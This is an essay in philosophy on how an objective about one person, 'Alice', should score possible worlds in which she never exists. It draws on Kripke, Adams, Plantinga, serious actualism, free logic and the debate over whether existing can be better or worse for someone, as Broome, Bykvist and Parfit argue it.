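# What a value about one person says of worlds in which that person does not exist

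## The question and a worked example

An objective about one person ranks possible histories by how that person fares in them. Parents, trustees and doctors have such objectives, and a designer can give one to a machine. They are mostly easy to apply while the person exists. A guardian whose job is to protect Alice's welfare knows to keep her fed, housed and out of traffic. It is much less clear how the guardian should score a history in which Alice's parents never met. Two debates bear on this problem. Logicians have argued since antiquity about how to evaluate a sentence whose subject does not exist, and moral philosophers have more recently argued about whether anyone can be better or worse off for having been born.

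### Naming one person across outcomes

An outcome, which philosophers call a possible world, is a complete way things could go, including who ever lives and how their lives go. Plantinga (1976), in *Actualism and possible worlds*, defined a possible world as a state of affairs that could obtain and that either includes or rules out every other state of affairs. Different outcomes contain different people, and Plantinga took it as obvious that there are some "in which you and I do not exist". An objective is a rule that scores or ranks outcomes. An optimizer is anything that tries to satisfy the rule as well as it can, such as a person, a committee or a program that searches through plans.

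An objective about Alice has to concern the same person in every outcome it ranks. A name can specify that person, but most descriptions can pick out different people in different outcomes. The philosopher Saul Kripke coined the term "rigid designator" for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never picks out anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "Hesperus", a name for Venus. "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also picks out Venus as things are, but if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, it might have picked out Mars. Similarly, "the eldest child in the house" might pick out Alice as things are and her brother in an outcome where she doesn't exist. In that outcome, an optimizer tasked with protecting the eldest child would still have someone to protect, but one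 tasked with protecting Alice would not. It doesn't matter what people in an outcome call her, because the name is part of the language used to describe the outcome. If her parents had named her Beatrice, we could still use "Alice" to refer to her when describing that outcome.

The remaining outcomes are those in which Alice does not exist. In 1971 Kripke wrote that the name has no referent in such a situation. Later he wrote that when someone says "suppose Hitler had never been born", the name still refers to Hitler, who would not exist in the situation described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the choice between these descriptions may make no substantive difference. On either account, the speaker already has the name because the actual world contains its bearer.

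Adams (1981), in *Actualism and Thisness*, worked out how such talk can make sense for someone who believes that there are no nonexistent people. He modelled a possible world as a "world-story", a set of propositions that could all be true together and that is as complete as it can be. The story of a world without Adams leaves him out, and does not include even the proposition that he never exists. His absence is "an observation that we make from our vantage point in the actual world". Similarly, someone who knows a family can see that Alice is missing from its photograph, though nothing in the picture records her absence.

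Adams distinguished truth *in* a world from truth *at* a world. A proposition is true in a world if it would be true were that world actual, and true at a world if it correctly describes that world from outside. "Alice never exists" is true at a world without Alice, but Adams held that it is not true in that world, because without Alice there would be no propositions about her. Plantinga thought there would still be such propositions, because each person has an essence, a property such as *being Alice*, that exists even in worlds where nobody has it. Both agree about which simple descriptions fit a world without her, and the example below relies only on that agreement.

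Adams thought that two worlds could differ only in that two people, neither of whom ever actually lives, had changed places. No actual proposition would distinguish those worlds, because there are no actual propositions about either person. On this view a name needs a real bearer, so the example assumes that Alice is a real person and that the author of the objective can refer to her. This sets aside the further puzzle of whom the name could mean to a planner working before she was conceived.

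### Five outcomes for Alice

Suppose we give each decade of Alice's life a number for how well it goes for her. A positive number means the decade is worth having, a negative number means it is bad for her, and zero is the boundary. Welfare does not really come in such neat units, but numbers make it easy to see where two rules disagree.

| Outcome | Welfare in each decade | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
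| Full life | 8, 8, 8, 3, 3 | 30 | 6 |
| Early death | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Hard life | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Miserable life | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Never born | no entries | open | open |

The example assumes that everyone else fares equally well in all five outcomes, and that each plan is certain to lead to one of them. Neither assumption is realistic (parents, for instance, usually care whether they have a child), but they keep the focus on Alice.

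Full life and Early death are identical for thirty years. Alice then dies in Early death, while in Full life she lives two more decades that are less good than the earlier ones but still worth having. Those decades add 6 to her total welfare and lower her average from 8 to 6, so a rule that adds up welfare ranks Full life higher and a rule that averages it ranks Early death higher. Everyone can agree on this arithmetic, whatever their view of nonexistence.

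An outcome contains a person if she lives at any time in it. Early death therefore contains Alice and Never born does not, though the two are easy to confuse because both lack her at some point. Early death has thirty years of facts about her, a total and an average, and people in it can go on using her name after she dies. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that names seem to refer to the same individual across times much as they do across worlds, though it also cites cautions about the analogy.) When Adams writes of worlds in which he does not exist, he means worlds in which he never exists at any time, as Alice never does in Never born.

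The difference also limits which worlds a plan can lead to. A plan that kills Alice at thirty leads to Early death. It cannot lead to Never born, because nothing that happens to a living person can make it true that she never lived. Whether the blank decades after a death should be treated the same as a wholly blank life is a moral question that the definitions don't settle.

### Two readings of the same instruction

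"Protect Alice's welfare" might mean keeping harm away from her or making sure her life goes well. Both readings are ambiguous, so the example uses exact definitions. "Alice suffers" means that at least one of her decades falls below zero. "Alice does well" means that she has at least one decade and none falls below 3.

The first example is an objective about harm, which could be written as "It is not the case that Alice suffers" or as "Alice is free of suffering". The two wordings are equivalent in any outcome where Alice exists. In Never born, the first wording is true because there is no Alice to suffer. The second seems to require Alice to exist, because being free of suffering looks like a condition that somebody has to be in.

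Plantinga found the same split in the sentence "Ford is not ingenuous", about Gerald Ford, then the American president. On one reading, the sentence attributes a property to Ford, the lack of ingenuousness, and is true only in worlds where Ford exists to have it. On the other reading, it denies that Ford is ingenuous, and is true in every world where "Ford is ingenuous" is false, including every world without Ford. The readings differ in scope, meaning how much of the sentence the word "not" governs.

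The denial half of this goes back at least to Aristotle, who held in *Categories* that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is ill" is false and "Socrates is not ill" is true. In a companion passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) quotes, he added that "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" are then both false, although one of them must be true while Socrates exists. Corkum, in *Empty Negations and Existential Import in Aristotle*, summarises the position as holding that affirmations about an absent subject are all false and negations about him are all true. So the falsehood of "Alice is ill" does not prove that Alice is well. Aristotle's example does not distinguish a man who has ceased to exist from one who never existed, since Socrates had died about fifteen years before Aristotle was born and the passage does not separate the two cases.

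Adams turned the same intuitions into a procedure for working out what is true at a world that lacks a given person:

1. Count as true everything that the world-story contains.
2. For every simple proposition that ascribes a property to the missing person, count its negation as true.
3. Add whatever follows by the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if".

The second step assumes serious actualism, the thesis that nothing can have a property in a world where it does not exist. Adams applied the procedure to the idea that he might have been a fish. At a world without him, "it is not the case that I am a fish" is true. "I am a non-fish" is false, because it means that he is something other than a fish, and he does not exist there. "If I exist, I am a fish" is true, since logicians count a conditional of this kind as true whenever its if-part is false.

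That last result matters for the other meaning of "protect", seeing to it that her life goes well. Here too an author can naturally write either "if Alice lives, she does well" or "Alice lives and does well". Alice does not live in Never born, so the conditional is true there because its if-part is false. "Alice lives and does well" is false there because it requires her to live.

Even phrasing an objective with "if" does not settle whether it requires the person to exist. Plantinga observed that "if Socrates is wise, someone is wise" has a reading on which it attributes to Socrates the property of being such that, if he is wise, then someone is. On this reading it is true only in worlds that contain him. The corresponding objective, "Alice is such that, if she lives, she does well", requires Alice to exist. Since any outcome that contains her is one in which she lives at some time, this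 objective is equivalent to "Alice lives and does well".

Here is how the four wordings fare when Adams's procedure fills in the last column.

| Objective | Full life | Early death | Hard life | Miserable life | Never born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that Alice suffers | true | true | true | false | true |
| Alice is free of suffering | true | true | true | false | false |
| If Alice lives, she does well | true | true | false | false | true |
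| Alice lives and does well | true | true | false | false | false |

The top two rows differ only in the Never born column, and so do the bottom two, so nobody can learn from Alice's life which wording the author had in mind. Fifty years of excellent care by a guardian would fit either one. I suspect people rarely notice the ambiguity because the person in question exists in every case they have dealt with.

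The "true" cells of the last column are cases of vacuous satisfaction, which means that a condition about a thing is met only because the thing is absent. By the same reasoning that makes "if I exist, I am a fish" true, "if Alice lives, she suffers" is true at Never born. Someone who wanted Alice to suffer, and wrote that wish as a conditional, would therefore be fully satisfied by the same outcome as her guardian.

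We can't use English grammar to choose between the wordings. Adams did not claim that ordinary speakers distinguish denials from attributions as his rules do, and he called the rules at worst "a minor regimentation" of how people talk. For example, a nurse who says "Alice isn't suffering" is describing a patient, but a relative who says it after the funeral may mean only that there is no more suffering.

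The relative's remark shows that the two readings can also differ over death when an objective refers to times. "In every decade, if Alice is alive, that decade scores at least 3" is true at Early death, but "In all five decades Alice is alive and scores at least 3" is false there, because Alice is not alive in two of the decades. An author who chose a wording with Never born in mind may still have to choose again for the years after a death.

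### The possible answers for Never born

An objective might be satisfied in Never born, as the denial and the conditional are, or violated, as the wordings that require Alice to be alive are.

If the objective assigns scores, it might also give Never born a number. By convention the sum of an empty list is zero, so a program that totals Alice's decades will probably return 0 for Never born even if nobody decided that it should. The average of an empty list is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so a program that averages her decades will return an error unless its author has specified another result. An author could also ignore the arithmetic and choose a number on moral grounds.

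The remaining possibility is that there is no verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* explains that the logician Arthur Prior held that nobody can even state a proposition about a person in a world where that person does not exist, and concluded that such a proposition is neither true nor false there. The entry uses the present Pope, Robert Prevost, as its example. It is true that Prevost is not a proton, but in a world without Prevost the statement has no truth value, even though it is a denial. On Prior's principle, all four entries in the last column of the table above would be blank, including the two that read "true". The encyclopedia regards both Prior's and Adams's ways of evaluating worlds as coherent, so we cannot choose between them on consistency alone.

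Logicians have systems for most of these options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides "free logics", which drop the usual assumption that every name refers to something, by how they treat simple statements with an empty name. Negative free logic makes all of them false, so "Alice is free of suffering" and "Alice's welfare is zero" are both false in Never born. Positive free logic allows some of them to be true, which could include the claim that her welfare there is zero. Neutral free logic gives them a third value that is neither truth nor falsehood. An optimizer whose objective returned that third value for Never born could rank the other four outcomes but not that one. How it handled Never born would depend on what its designer had specified for that case, if anything.

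## The view that a person has no properties where she does not exist

Adams's procedure for filling in the Never born column assumes serious actualism, on which Alice has no properties and stands in no relations in a world without her. If the thesis is wrong, Alice may have some properties in Never born. If freedom from suffering is one of them, "Alice is free of suffering" is true there, as is "It is not the case that Alice suffers", so an author would not need to choose carefully between those wordings.

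### The thesis and its formula

Plain actualism is the thesis that everything there is exists. Possibilists think that there are also merely possible things, which don't exist but could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism* (2000) illustrates the dispute with "Aliens", beings so unlike us that nothing that exists could have been one. Still, there could have been Aliens. A possibilist explains this by saying that there are things that would have been Aliens if they had existed. An actualist denies that there are such things and has to explain the possibility in some other way. Similarly, if Alice's parents never had a second daughter, a possibilist can hold that there is a second daughter who doesn't exist, but an actualist cannot.

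Alice exists, so plain actualists and possibilists can agree that there is such a person. Serious actualism concerns whether she has properties in worlds where she does not exist. Someone could therefore accept plain actualism and reject serious actualism, holding that there are no nonexistent people but that Alice would have had the property of not existing if her parents had never met.

For a single property, the formula for serious actualism is:

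□∀x□(Fx → ∃y(y = x))

The box means "necessarily", ∀x means "for everything x", ∃y means "there is something y", and F stands for any property. The last part, that x is identical to something, is the usual way to write that x exists. The formula means that, necessarily, whatever there is could not have had F without existing.

Fritz (2023), in *Being Somehow Without (Possibly) Being Something*, explains why the formula needs both boxes. Without any boxes, it would mean only that everything with F is something, which is trivial. Adding a box only at the front would leave it trivial, because "everything" would then cover, for each world, just the things that exist in that world. The inner box lets us pick out Alice in the actual world, where she exists, and ask about her in worlds where she doesn't. The outer box extends the thesis to people who could have existed but don't, such as the sister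 Alice never had.

The version for relations has a box before each quantifier, so it also covers things that could not have existed together. If "better for Alice" expresses a relation that can hold only if Alice exists, the thesis also limits how we can compare Never born with the other outcomes.

### Why many philosophers accept it

Much of the support for the thesis comes from intuition. *Serious Actualism and Nonexistence* (Masterman 2024) collects some of the firmest statements of it. Williamson asked, "How could a thing be propertied were there no such thing to be propertied?" Kment wrote that the only justification he could offer was that the principle seemed obviously true to him. Adams gave slightly more of a reason, which was that to have a property is to be a certain way, and nothing can be a certain way without being.

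Fritz gives the example of a knife made of a particular handle and blade. Suppose this knife could not have been made of any other parts. If nobody had ever joined these two, the knife would not have existed. It is hard to believe that it would still have been a knife, or sharp, or heavier than a spoon.

Williamson accepts the thesis, but it has very little effect on his view because he holds that everything exists necessarily, and therefore that no world lacks anyone. The thesis makes a significant difference only for people who think that Alice might not have existed.

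Plantinga used serious actualism to answer an old argument for nonexistent objects, as Matthew Davidson explains in his introduction to Plantinga's *Essays in the Metaphysics of Modality* (2003). The argument starts from the fact that "Socrates does not exist" could have been true. A true statement about Socrates seems to require that there be a Socrates, so if that statement had been true, there would have been someone who did not exist. Plantinga answered that only statements that attribute a property require a subject in this way, and that "Socrates does not exist" is a denial. His answer works only if no attribution can be true of an absent person, not even an attribution of nonexistence, and serious actualism guarantees this.

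According to the thesis, Alice is not human at Never born, and is not even identical to herself. This does not mean that she could have been something other than human. Plantinga argues similarly that if Socrates had not existed, he would have had no properties at all, but that it is "sheer confusion" to conclude that he could have been a number, or distinct from himself.

Some philosophers have the contrary intuition. Salmon held that possible individuals who do not exist have the property of nonexistence and any properties that follow from it, such as not being a philosopher. If someone asks what Alice would have been if her parents had never met, "nonexistent" sounds like a correct answer. Fritz contrasts Salmon's judgement with Williamson's and concludes that the matter needs more systematic arguments.

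### The argument from nonexistence

Fine and Pollock each published such an argument against serious actualism in 1985. Masterman's version of it uses open sentences, which are sentences with a blank in them, like "x suffers" or "x is taller than everyone". It relies on two principles about properties:

- **Extent.** For every open sentence with one blank, there is a property of being a thing that satisfies it. For a sentence φ(x), logicians write this property as λx.φ(x).
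- **Application.** Necessarily, a thing has the property if and only if it satisfies the sentence.

With *a* as a name for Alice, the argument runs as follows:

1. "x is not identical to anything" is an open sentence, so by Extent there is a property of not being identical to anything, λx.¬∃y(y = x). This is the property of nonexistence.
2. Alice might not have existed: ◇¬∃y(y = a), where the diamond means "possibly".
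3. By Application, it is necessary that Alice has the property of nonexistence if and only if she is not identical to anything.
4. So it is possible that Alice does not exist and has the property of nonexistence.
5. Serious actualism rules out that possibility, so serious actualism is false.

The reasoning is valid even in K, a very weak modal logic, so a serious actualist has to reject a premise. One who thinks that Alice might not have existed has to reject Extent or Application.

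Masterman defends Extent by describing properties as the ways in which things can be alike or differ. A serious actualist might reply that nonexistence is not such a way, because no two things differ in that one exists and the other doesn't. (Discussing the supposed property of existence in 1918, Russell complained that a predicate that could not conceivably be false has no point.) Masterman answers that a property need only be a way in which things can be alike *or* differ, and doesn't have to divide them into two groups. Masterman adds that things do differ over nonexistence when we consider other worlds, since Alice doesn't exist in some worlds where her brother does.

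The second answer seems weak to me. A serious actualist can describe the same difference using properties that the siblings have in the actual world, where both exist. Alice has the property of possibly not existing while her brother is alive, and she doesn't need any properties in worlds where she doesn't exist.

But dropping nonexistence from the list of properties would not save the thesis, because the argument works equally well with "x does not suffer". Alice does not suffer at Never born, so by Application she has the property of not suffering there, even though she does not exist there. To block every such argument by restricting Extent, a serious actualist would have to give up a great many ordinary negative properties.

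Application is therefore the more important premise, and it directly affects how to word an objective. It makes "Alice has the property of not suffering" equivalent to "It is not the case that Alice suffers" at every world, including Never born. Fine thought this was the natural way to talk about properties, because he held that attributing a property to a thing is just asserting the corresponding sentence about it.

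A serious actualist can instead add a clause to Application, so that a thing has the property if and only if it *exists and* satisfies the sentence. Nonexistence then becomes a property that nothing could have. Masterman objects that this complicates a simple and elegant principle, though he accepts that we should judge whole packages of views and not single principles. The extra clause seems a minor drawback for anyone who shares Williamson's intuition, but it is a larger one for someone who has no firm view about absent people and mainly wants a tidy theory of properties.

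In *Serious Actualism and Higher-Order Predication*, Jacinto argues that serious actualism, together with some minimal assumptions, implies that there is a property for every condition. Like Williamson, he also thinks that everything exists necessarily, so he can keep Application too and reject the premise that Alice might not have existed.

### Plantinga's derivation from plain actualism

If serious actualism followed from plain actualism, then anyone who denied that there are nonexistent people would have to accept it, whatever its cost to a theory of properties. Plantinga changed his mind about whether it does. He thought so in 1979, denied it in 1983, and in 1985 replied to Pollock with a derivation. With Alice in place of his example, Socrates, it goes like this:

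1. Necessarily, if a property has an instance, then there is something that has it.
2. Necessarily, whatever has a property exists. (Plantinga took this to follow from plain actualism.)
3. So, necessarily, nothing has the property of nonexistence, because anything that had it would exist.
4. Necessarily, if Alice has a property, she has it together with existence or together with nonexistence.
5. So, necessarily, if Alice has a property, she exists.

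Masterman, following Pollock, objects that the derivation puts "necessarily" in the wrong place. "Necessarily, whatever has a property exists" has the form □∀x(Fx → ∃y(y = x)), with a box only at the front. Fritz's explanation of the formula shows that it is a trivial claim about the things that exist in each world. Alice does not exist in Never born, so the formula implies nothing about her there. Pollock said that there is something that could have failed to exist and would then have had a property. He did not say that there could be something that doesn't exist.

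Plantinga's opening premise might be used to fill this gap. If Alice has nonexistence at Never born, then nonexistence has an instance there, so something there has it, and by actualism that thing exists. Fine and Pollock would reject this use of the premise, because they think Alice can have a property at a world without being one of the things there are in it. The premise sounds obvious for things that exist in the world in question, but neither side disputes those cases.

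I think the objection succeeds against this derivation. It doesn't rule out other derivations, and Bergmann offered one in *A new argument from actualism to serious actualism* (1996). But pointing out that there are no nonexistent people isn't enough to reach a verdict on Never born.

### Masterman's weaker thesis

Masterman accepts that the argument from nonexistence refutes the strict thesis, and proposes a weaker one that uses the distinction between truth in a world and truth at a world. Einheuser, in *Inner and Outer Truth*, had already applied that distinction to serious actualism, though Masterman thinks that her formula for the weaker thesis fails. His own version is:

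For any world w, thing x and property F, if it is true *in* w that x has F, then it is true *in* w that x exists.

Masterman can now keep both Extent and Application. He understands ordinary possibility and necessity as truth *at* worlds, so he can say that Alice has the property of nonexistence at Never born. It is not true *in* Never born that she has it, because if Never born were actual, there would be no propositions about Alice to be true. Plantinga had made a similar concession in his 1985 reply to Pollock, where he said that there are many worlds at which Socrates satisfies the condition of not existing, but none in which he does.

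Masterman's argument for the weaker thesis starts from three principles about language. A sentence is meaningful only if there is a proposition that it expresses. A sentence is true only if it is meaningful. A proposition expressed by a sentence is true only if the sentence is true. Together these principles imply that a proposition cannot be true without existing. Masterman also assumes that a proposition about Alice exists only if Alice does. Suppose it is true in some world that Alice is tall. If that world were actual, the proposition that she is tall would be true, so the proposition would exist, and therefore Alice would too. So it is true in that world that she exists.

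The principle that ties true propositions to true sentences looks doubtful for worlds without speakers. It could have been true that it was raining even if nobody had ever said anything. But Masterman could drop the principle and assume instead that truth requires existence. Many philosophers accept this assumption, though Fine and Salmon do not.

The assumption that propositions about Alice depend on Alice is more controversial. Plantinga argued against it in 1983. Applied to Alice, his argument is that the proposition that she does not exist could have been true. If it had been true, it would have existed and she would not have, so it can exist without her.

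People who believe in the dependence reply that a proposition can be possible without being possibly true. Plantinga could make sense of this only if "possible" meant "possibly not false", which he thought far too weak. On that reading, "Socrates is a philosopher and Socrates is not a philosopher" would also be possible, because in a world without Socrates it would not exist and so would not be false. Adams's procedure avoids this problem by applying ordinary logic to what is true at a world. No contradiction is true at any world, but "Alice does not exist" is true at Never born.

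In *Contingentism and fragile worlds*, Masterman (2024) later raised a difficulty for this use of possible worlds. He combines serious actualism with the view that some propositions might not have existed, and argues that every possible world then depends for its existence on every proposition. If so, then without Alice there would have been no propositions about her, and so none of these worlds. He argues that this clashes with the principle that whatever is true at all worlds is necessary. He concludes that philosophers who hold both views have serious work to do before they use worlds to solve their other problems, and says that this applies to his own repair too.

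Even if the repair works, it has little bearing on objectives, because the weaker thesis restricts only what is true *in* a world. An author who scores outcomes in advance describes them from outside, so what matters is truth *at* a world. "Alice is in agony" could be true at Never born without violating the weaker thesis. Nobody believes that Alice is in agony there, but the reason has to come from the nature of agony. Someone who adopts the weaker thesis therefore still has to work out, for each property, whether Alice could have it in Never born.

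### Objections from propositions and sentences

Other arguments against the strict thesis concern things other than people, such as propositions. Fritz uses higher-order logic, which allows generalisations about propositions and properties as well as about ordinary things. "If Alice is well, then Alice is well" is a tautology, so it should be true at every world. Higher-order logicians usually treat "if" as a relation between propositions, so the proposition that Alice is well stands in a relation to itself at every world. If serious actualism applies to propositions too, that proposition has to exist at every world, including Never born. Nobody who thinks that propositions about Alice depend on her can accept this.

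Denying that the tautology is true at Never born doesn't help much. The extended thesis implies that "it is not the case that Alice is well" can be true only if the proposition that she is well exists. That claim is an "if" statement, and the proposition that Alice is not well is one of its parts, so by the same thesis that proposition must exist at every world.

A serious actualist can reply that "if" and "not" are only devices for building sentences and do not stand for relations or properties. Masterman calls this a well-motivated view with a long history, though Fritz thinks it has significant drawbacks. Masterman also doubts that serious actualists should extend their view to logical words. In Alice's case, one can hold that absent *people* have no properties without having a theory of absent propositions.

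Masterman, in *Serious Actualism, Typography, and Incompossible Sentences*, makes a similar argument using inscriptions on a whiteboard. He writes "There are no philosophers" and then "There are no two distinct things which are philosophers". It seems necessary that if the first inscription is true, so is the second. But his pen could have broken after he wrote the first, and then the second would apparently have been true without existing.

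A serious actualist could say that people who make such claims are assuming that both inscriptions exist. This is the same as adding "if Alice lives" to an objective. Masterman argues that this reply fails for kinds of sentence that we define partly by how they look on the page. A serious actualist could also deny that an inscription nobody wrote could be true, and Masterman admits that he has no conclusive argument against that, so I don't find the whiteboard case very troubling.

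Salmon called serious actualism "a confused and misguided prejudice", and Berto agreed. Reicher defends it against both in *In Defence of "Serious Actualism"* (2024).

### Which properties Alice needs to exist to have

An existence-entailing property is one that a thing can have in a world only if it exists in that world. The strict thesis is that all properties are existence-entailing, but Fine, Pollock and Masterman hold that some are not. On their view, we have to work out which properties are existence-entailing and which are not.

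Being in pain seems to be existence-entailing, since pain needs someone to feel it. Having a welfare level seems to be existence-entailing too. Alice's level in the other four outcomes depends on things like her health and how much she enjoys her life, and in Never born there are no such facts about her. Someone could claim that not existing is itself a welfare level, but that claim would need an argument.

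Not existing is the clearest example of a property that is not existence-entailing, if it is a property at all. Not being in pain is another example, if it means only that the person satisfies "x is not in pain".

Being remembered and being admired are harder to classify, because the usual examples involve the dead. In Early death, Alice's friends remember her after she dies at thirty. But she exists in Early death, so the example does not count against a thesis about worlds where she never exists. In Never born, nobody remembers her, because nobody ever met her. Her would-be parents might daydream about a daughter, but on Adams's account none of their thoughts would be about Alice.

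Being admired from another world is a better candidate for a property that a person has where she does not exist. We can admire the actual Alice while we think about Never born, and we might say that even there she is someone whom people in the actual world admire. Plantinga called properties of this sort "world-indexed" and held that a person has them only in worlds where she exists. Someone who rejects the strict thesis can allow that she also has them in worlds where she does not exist.

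| Property | At Never born, on the strict thesis | At Never born, if Application holds without an extra clause |
|---|---|---|
| Being in pain | no | no |
| Having a welfare level | no | no, unless absence counts as a level |
| Not being in pain | no | yes |
| Not existing | no | yes |
| Being remembered by people there | no | no |
| Being admired by people in the actual world | no | perhaps |

The columns differ only over negative properties and attitudes from elsewhere. Alice feels nothing in Never born on either view, so an author who cares about her experiences can know there will be none without settling the dispute.

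### Alice's welfare in Never born

If a person can have a welfare level only in worlds where she exists, then "Alice's welfare is n" is false at Never born for every number n, including zero. So if a program returns 0 for her total there, that 0 is not a welfare level she has.

"Alice's welfare is below n" is false at Never born for the same reason, so "it is not the case that her welfare is below n" is true there.

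Suppose that an objective about Alice has a threshold of 10 for her total welfare.

| Statement | Full life (30) | Early death (24) | Hard life (5) | Miserable life (−10) | Never born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her welfare is at least 10 | true | true | false | false | false |
| It is not the case that her welfare is below 10 | true | true | false | false | true |
| It is not the case that her welfare is above 10 | false | false | true | true | true |

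For ordinary numbers, "not below 10" and "at least 10" are the same condition. At Never born, Alice's welfare meets the first but not the second, because it is neither below 10, equal to 10 nor above 10. Similarly, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on computers includes a special value, "not a number", which is never less than, equal to or greater than any number. If Alice's welfare has that value, a test for "not below 10" passes and a test for "at least 10" fails.

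We can't conclude from this whether "not below 10" *should* count as a success at Never born. After a restaurant closes, a health inspector, whose job is to prevent food poisoning, and the owner, who wants people to eat well there, can agree that no diner got sick there in the following month, but only the inspector can count that as a success.

Two guardians who are both serious actualists could disagree about Alice in the same way. One wants to prevent her from having a life below 10, and is fully satisfied with Never born. The other wants her to have a life that reaches 10, and regards Never born as a failure. Yet they agree about every property that Alice has or lacks in that outcome.

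Persuading both guardians to give up serious actualism would not help, because they would have the same choice of objectives and would only need different wording. If Fine and Pollock are right, "Alice has the property of not being below 10" is also true at Never born, so the first guardian has one more way to write the same objective. The second can still write "Alice exists and her welfare is at least 10", which is false there on either view.

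An author could try to avoid the choice by counting an objective as met only if it is true *in* the outcome. If propositions about Alice depend on her, then nothing about her is true in Never born, not even a denial, and the first guardian would no longer succeed there. But scoring outcomes that way is itself a choice, and serious actualism gives no reason to prefer it to scoring them from outside.

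## The view that never existing is neither better nor worse for her

If Alice has no welfare level in Never born, that outcome cannot be ranked for her by comparing welfare levels, but it might still be better or worse for her in some other way. Comparativism is the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, and anti-comparativism denies this. Anti-comparativists hold that Full life is not better for Alice than Never born and that Miserable life is not worse for her. They also deny that either life is exactly as good for her as Never born, since that would also be a comparison.

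### Whose happiness has increased

One early version of the view came from a defence of utilitarianism, the theory that we should make people as happy as possible. Critics said that utilitarians must have as many children as they can, so long as the children would be more happy than miserable. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) asked in reply, "whose happiness has been increased as a result of his being born?" He answered that nobody's had, leaving aside side effects such as the happiness the parents may gain. "Happier" compares two conditions of the same person, and the child is not happier than before because there was no earlier time at which he had any degree of happiness.

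Narveson illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise, because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the country. The average rises, but no Fervian becomes happier. A happy new baby raises the average in the same way.

Narveson still thought that parents have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. His reason relies on the same logic that makes "if Alice lives, she does well" true at Never born. A duty to make everyone happy covers only people who exist, so Alice's parents can't break it by never having her. They break a duty not to inflict misery only if they inflict it on somebody, and in Miserable life they inflict it on Alice. So they do wrong in Miserable life but not in Never born, and Narveson can say this without claiming that Never born is better for Alice.

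Other anti-comparativists argue from what nonexistence is. *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) quotes several of them. The philosopher David Heyd objected that calling existence worse than nonexistence "presupposes the comparability of non-existence with life of a certain quality". The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote that "the 'unborn' aren't a class of people", and that it makes no sense to give the state of not being born any degree of wellbeing, "low or high or nil". Dasgupta did use a zero level of wellbeing, but he did not define it by comparison with nonexistence. Allen Buchanan and three co-authors said that nonexistence is not a condition, so it cannot be better or worse than any condition.

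### Broome's argument

A comparativist could agree with much of this. Perhaps Alice is no happier than she would have been, and perhaps she has no wellbeing in Never born, not even nil. It doesn't obviously follow that Full life is no better for her than Never born. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, gave a short argument that it is no better. Applied to Alice, and with each step written out, it goes like this:

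1. Suppose that Full life is better for Alice than Never born.
2. Then Never born is worse for Alice than Full life.
3. Then, if Alice had never lived, that would have been worse for her than Full life.
4. But if Alice had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for", so it would not have been worse for her.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Full life is not better for Alice than Never born.

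If we swap "better" and "worse" throughout, the argument shows that Miserable life is not worse for her than Never born. The argument also works with "equally good".

Hardly anyone objects to the move from step 1 to step 2, which assumes only that "worse" is the reverse of "better". The philosopher Jesper Ryberg denied that assumption, and Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, calls this as desperate as denying the link between "taller" and "shorter". Step 4 follows from serious actualism if "worse for" expresses a relation between outcomes and a person. Someone who rejects serious actualism might still accept step 4, on the ground that being worse off requires existing even if some other properties do not. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, are among the few who reject step 4.

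The argument depends on the move from step 2, a comparison we make in a world that contains Alice, to step 3, a claim about what would have been the case without her. That move needs a principle that Bykvist calls Accessibility: if one outcome is better or worse for a person than another, then it would still be so if it came about. The principle is easy to accept when Alice exists in both outcomes. If Early death is worse for her than Full life, then it would still be worse for her if it happened. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that we find Accessibility natural only because we are used to such cases, and they hold that Broome's argument is invalid without it.

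Bykvist accepts that Accessibility fails for some related notions, such as preference. Alice can prefer Full life to Never born, even though she would have had no preferences if she had never lived. But he thinks Accessibility holds for "better for" when it concerns benefits and harms, because to gain from something is to be better off than one would otherwise have been. If things would not have been worse for Alice had she never lived, she has not gained in this sense by living.

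He also gives a practical argument, about an act that would give Alice the Miserable life and affect nobody else, where the only alternative is Never born. Suppose we drop Accessibility and say that Miserable life is worse for her than Never born, but only if she exists. Suppose we also accept the common-sense principle that, other things being equal, an act is wrong if its outcome is worse for someone and better for nobody, and not wrong if its outcome is worse for nobody. If the agent acts, Alice exists, the outcome is worse for her, and the act is wrong. If the agent refrains, there is nobody for whom the act would have had a worse outcome, so it would not have been wrong. Whether the act is wrong then depends on whether the agent performs it, which doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

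The result is stranger with two possible children. If an agent must create one of them, and either would be miserable, then whichever child the agent creates, creating that child is wrong and creating the other would have been fine.

A comparativist can avoid the objection by changing the principle about wrongness. Bykvist mentions a theory that judges acts by the good and bad in their outcomes. He replies that this theory does not rely on the claim that existing is better or worse for anyone, so there is little point in defending the claim. This is a fair complaint, but it shows only that the comparisons may be unnecessary, not that they are false.

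### Good for her without being better for her

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the agenda for this debate, thought that anti-comparativism allows that Alice's parents can do something good for her by having her, or something bad for her by giving her the Miserable life. In a passage that Broome quotes, Parfit agreed that causing someone to exist "cannot be better for this person", but added that "it may be good for this person". McMahan (2013) takes the same position. On their view, causing Alice to exist is good for her if the good things in her life outweigh the bad ones. This is a judgement about the contents of her life, so it doesn't imply that Never born would have been bad for her.

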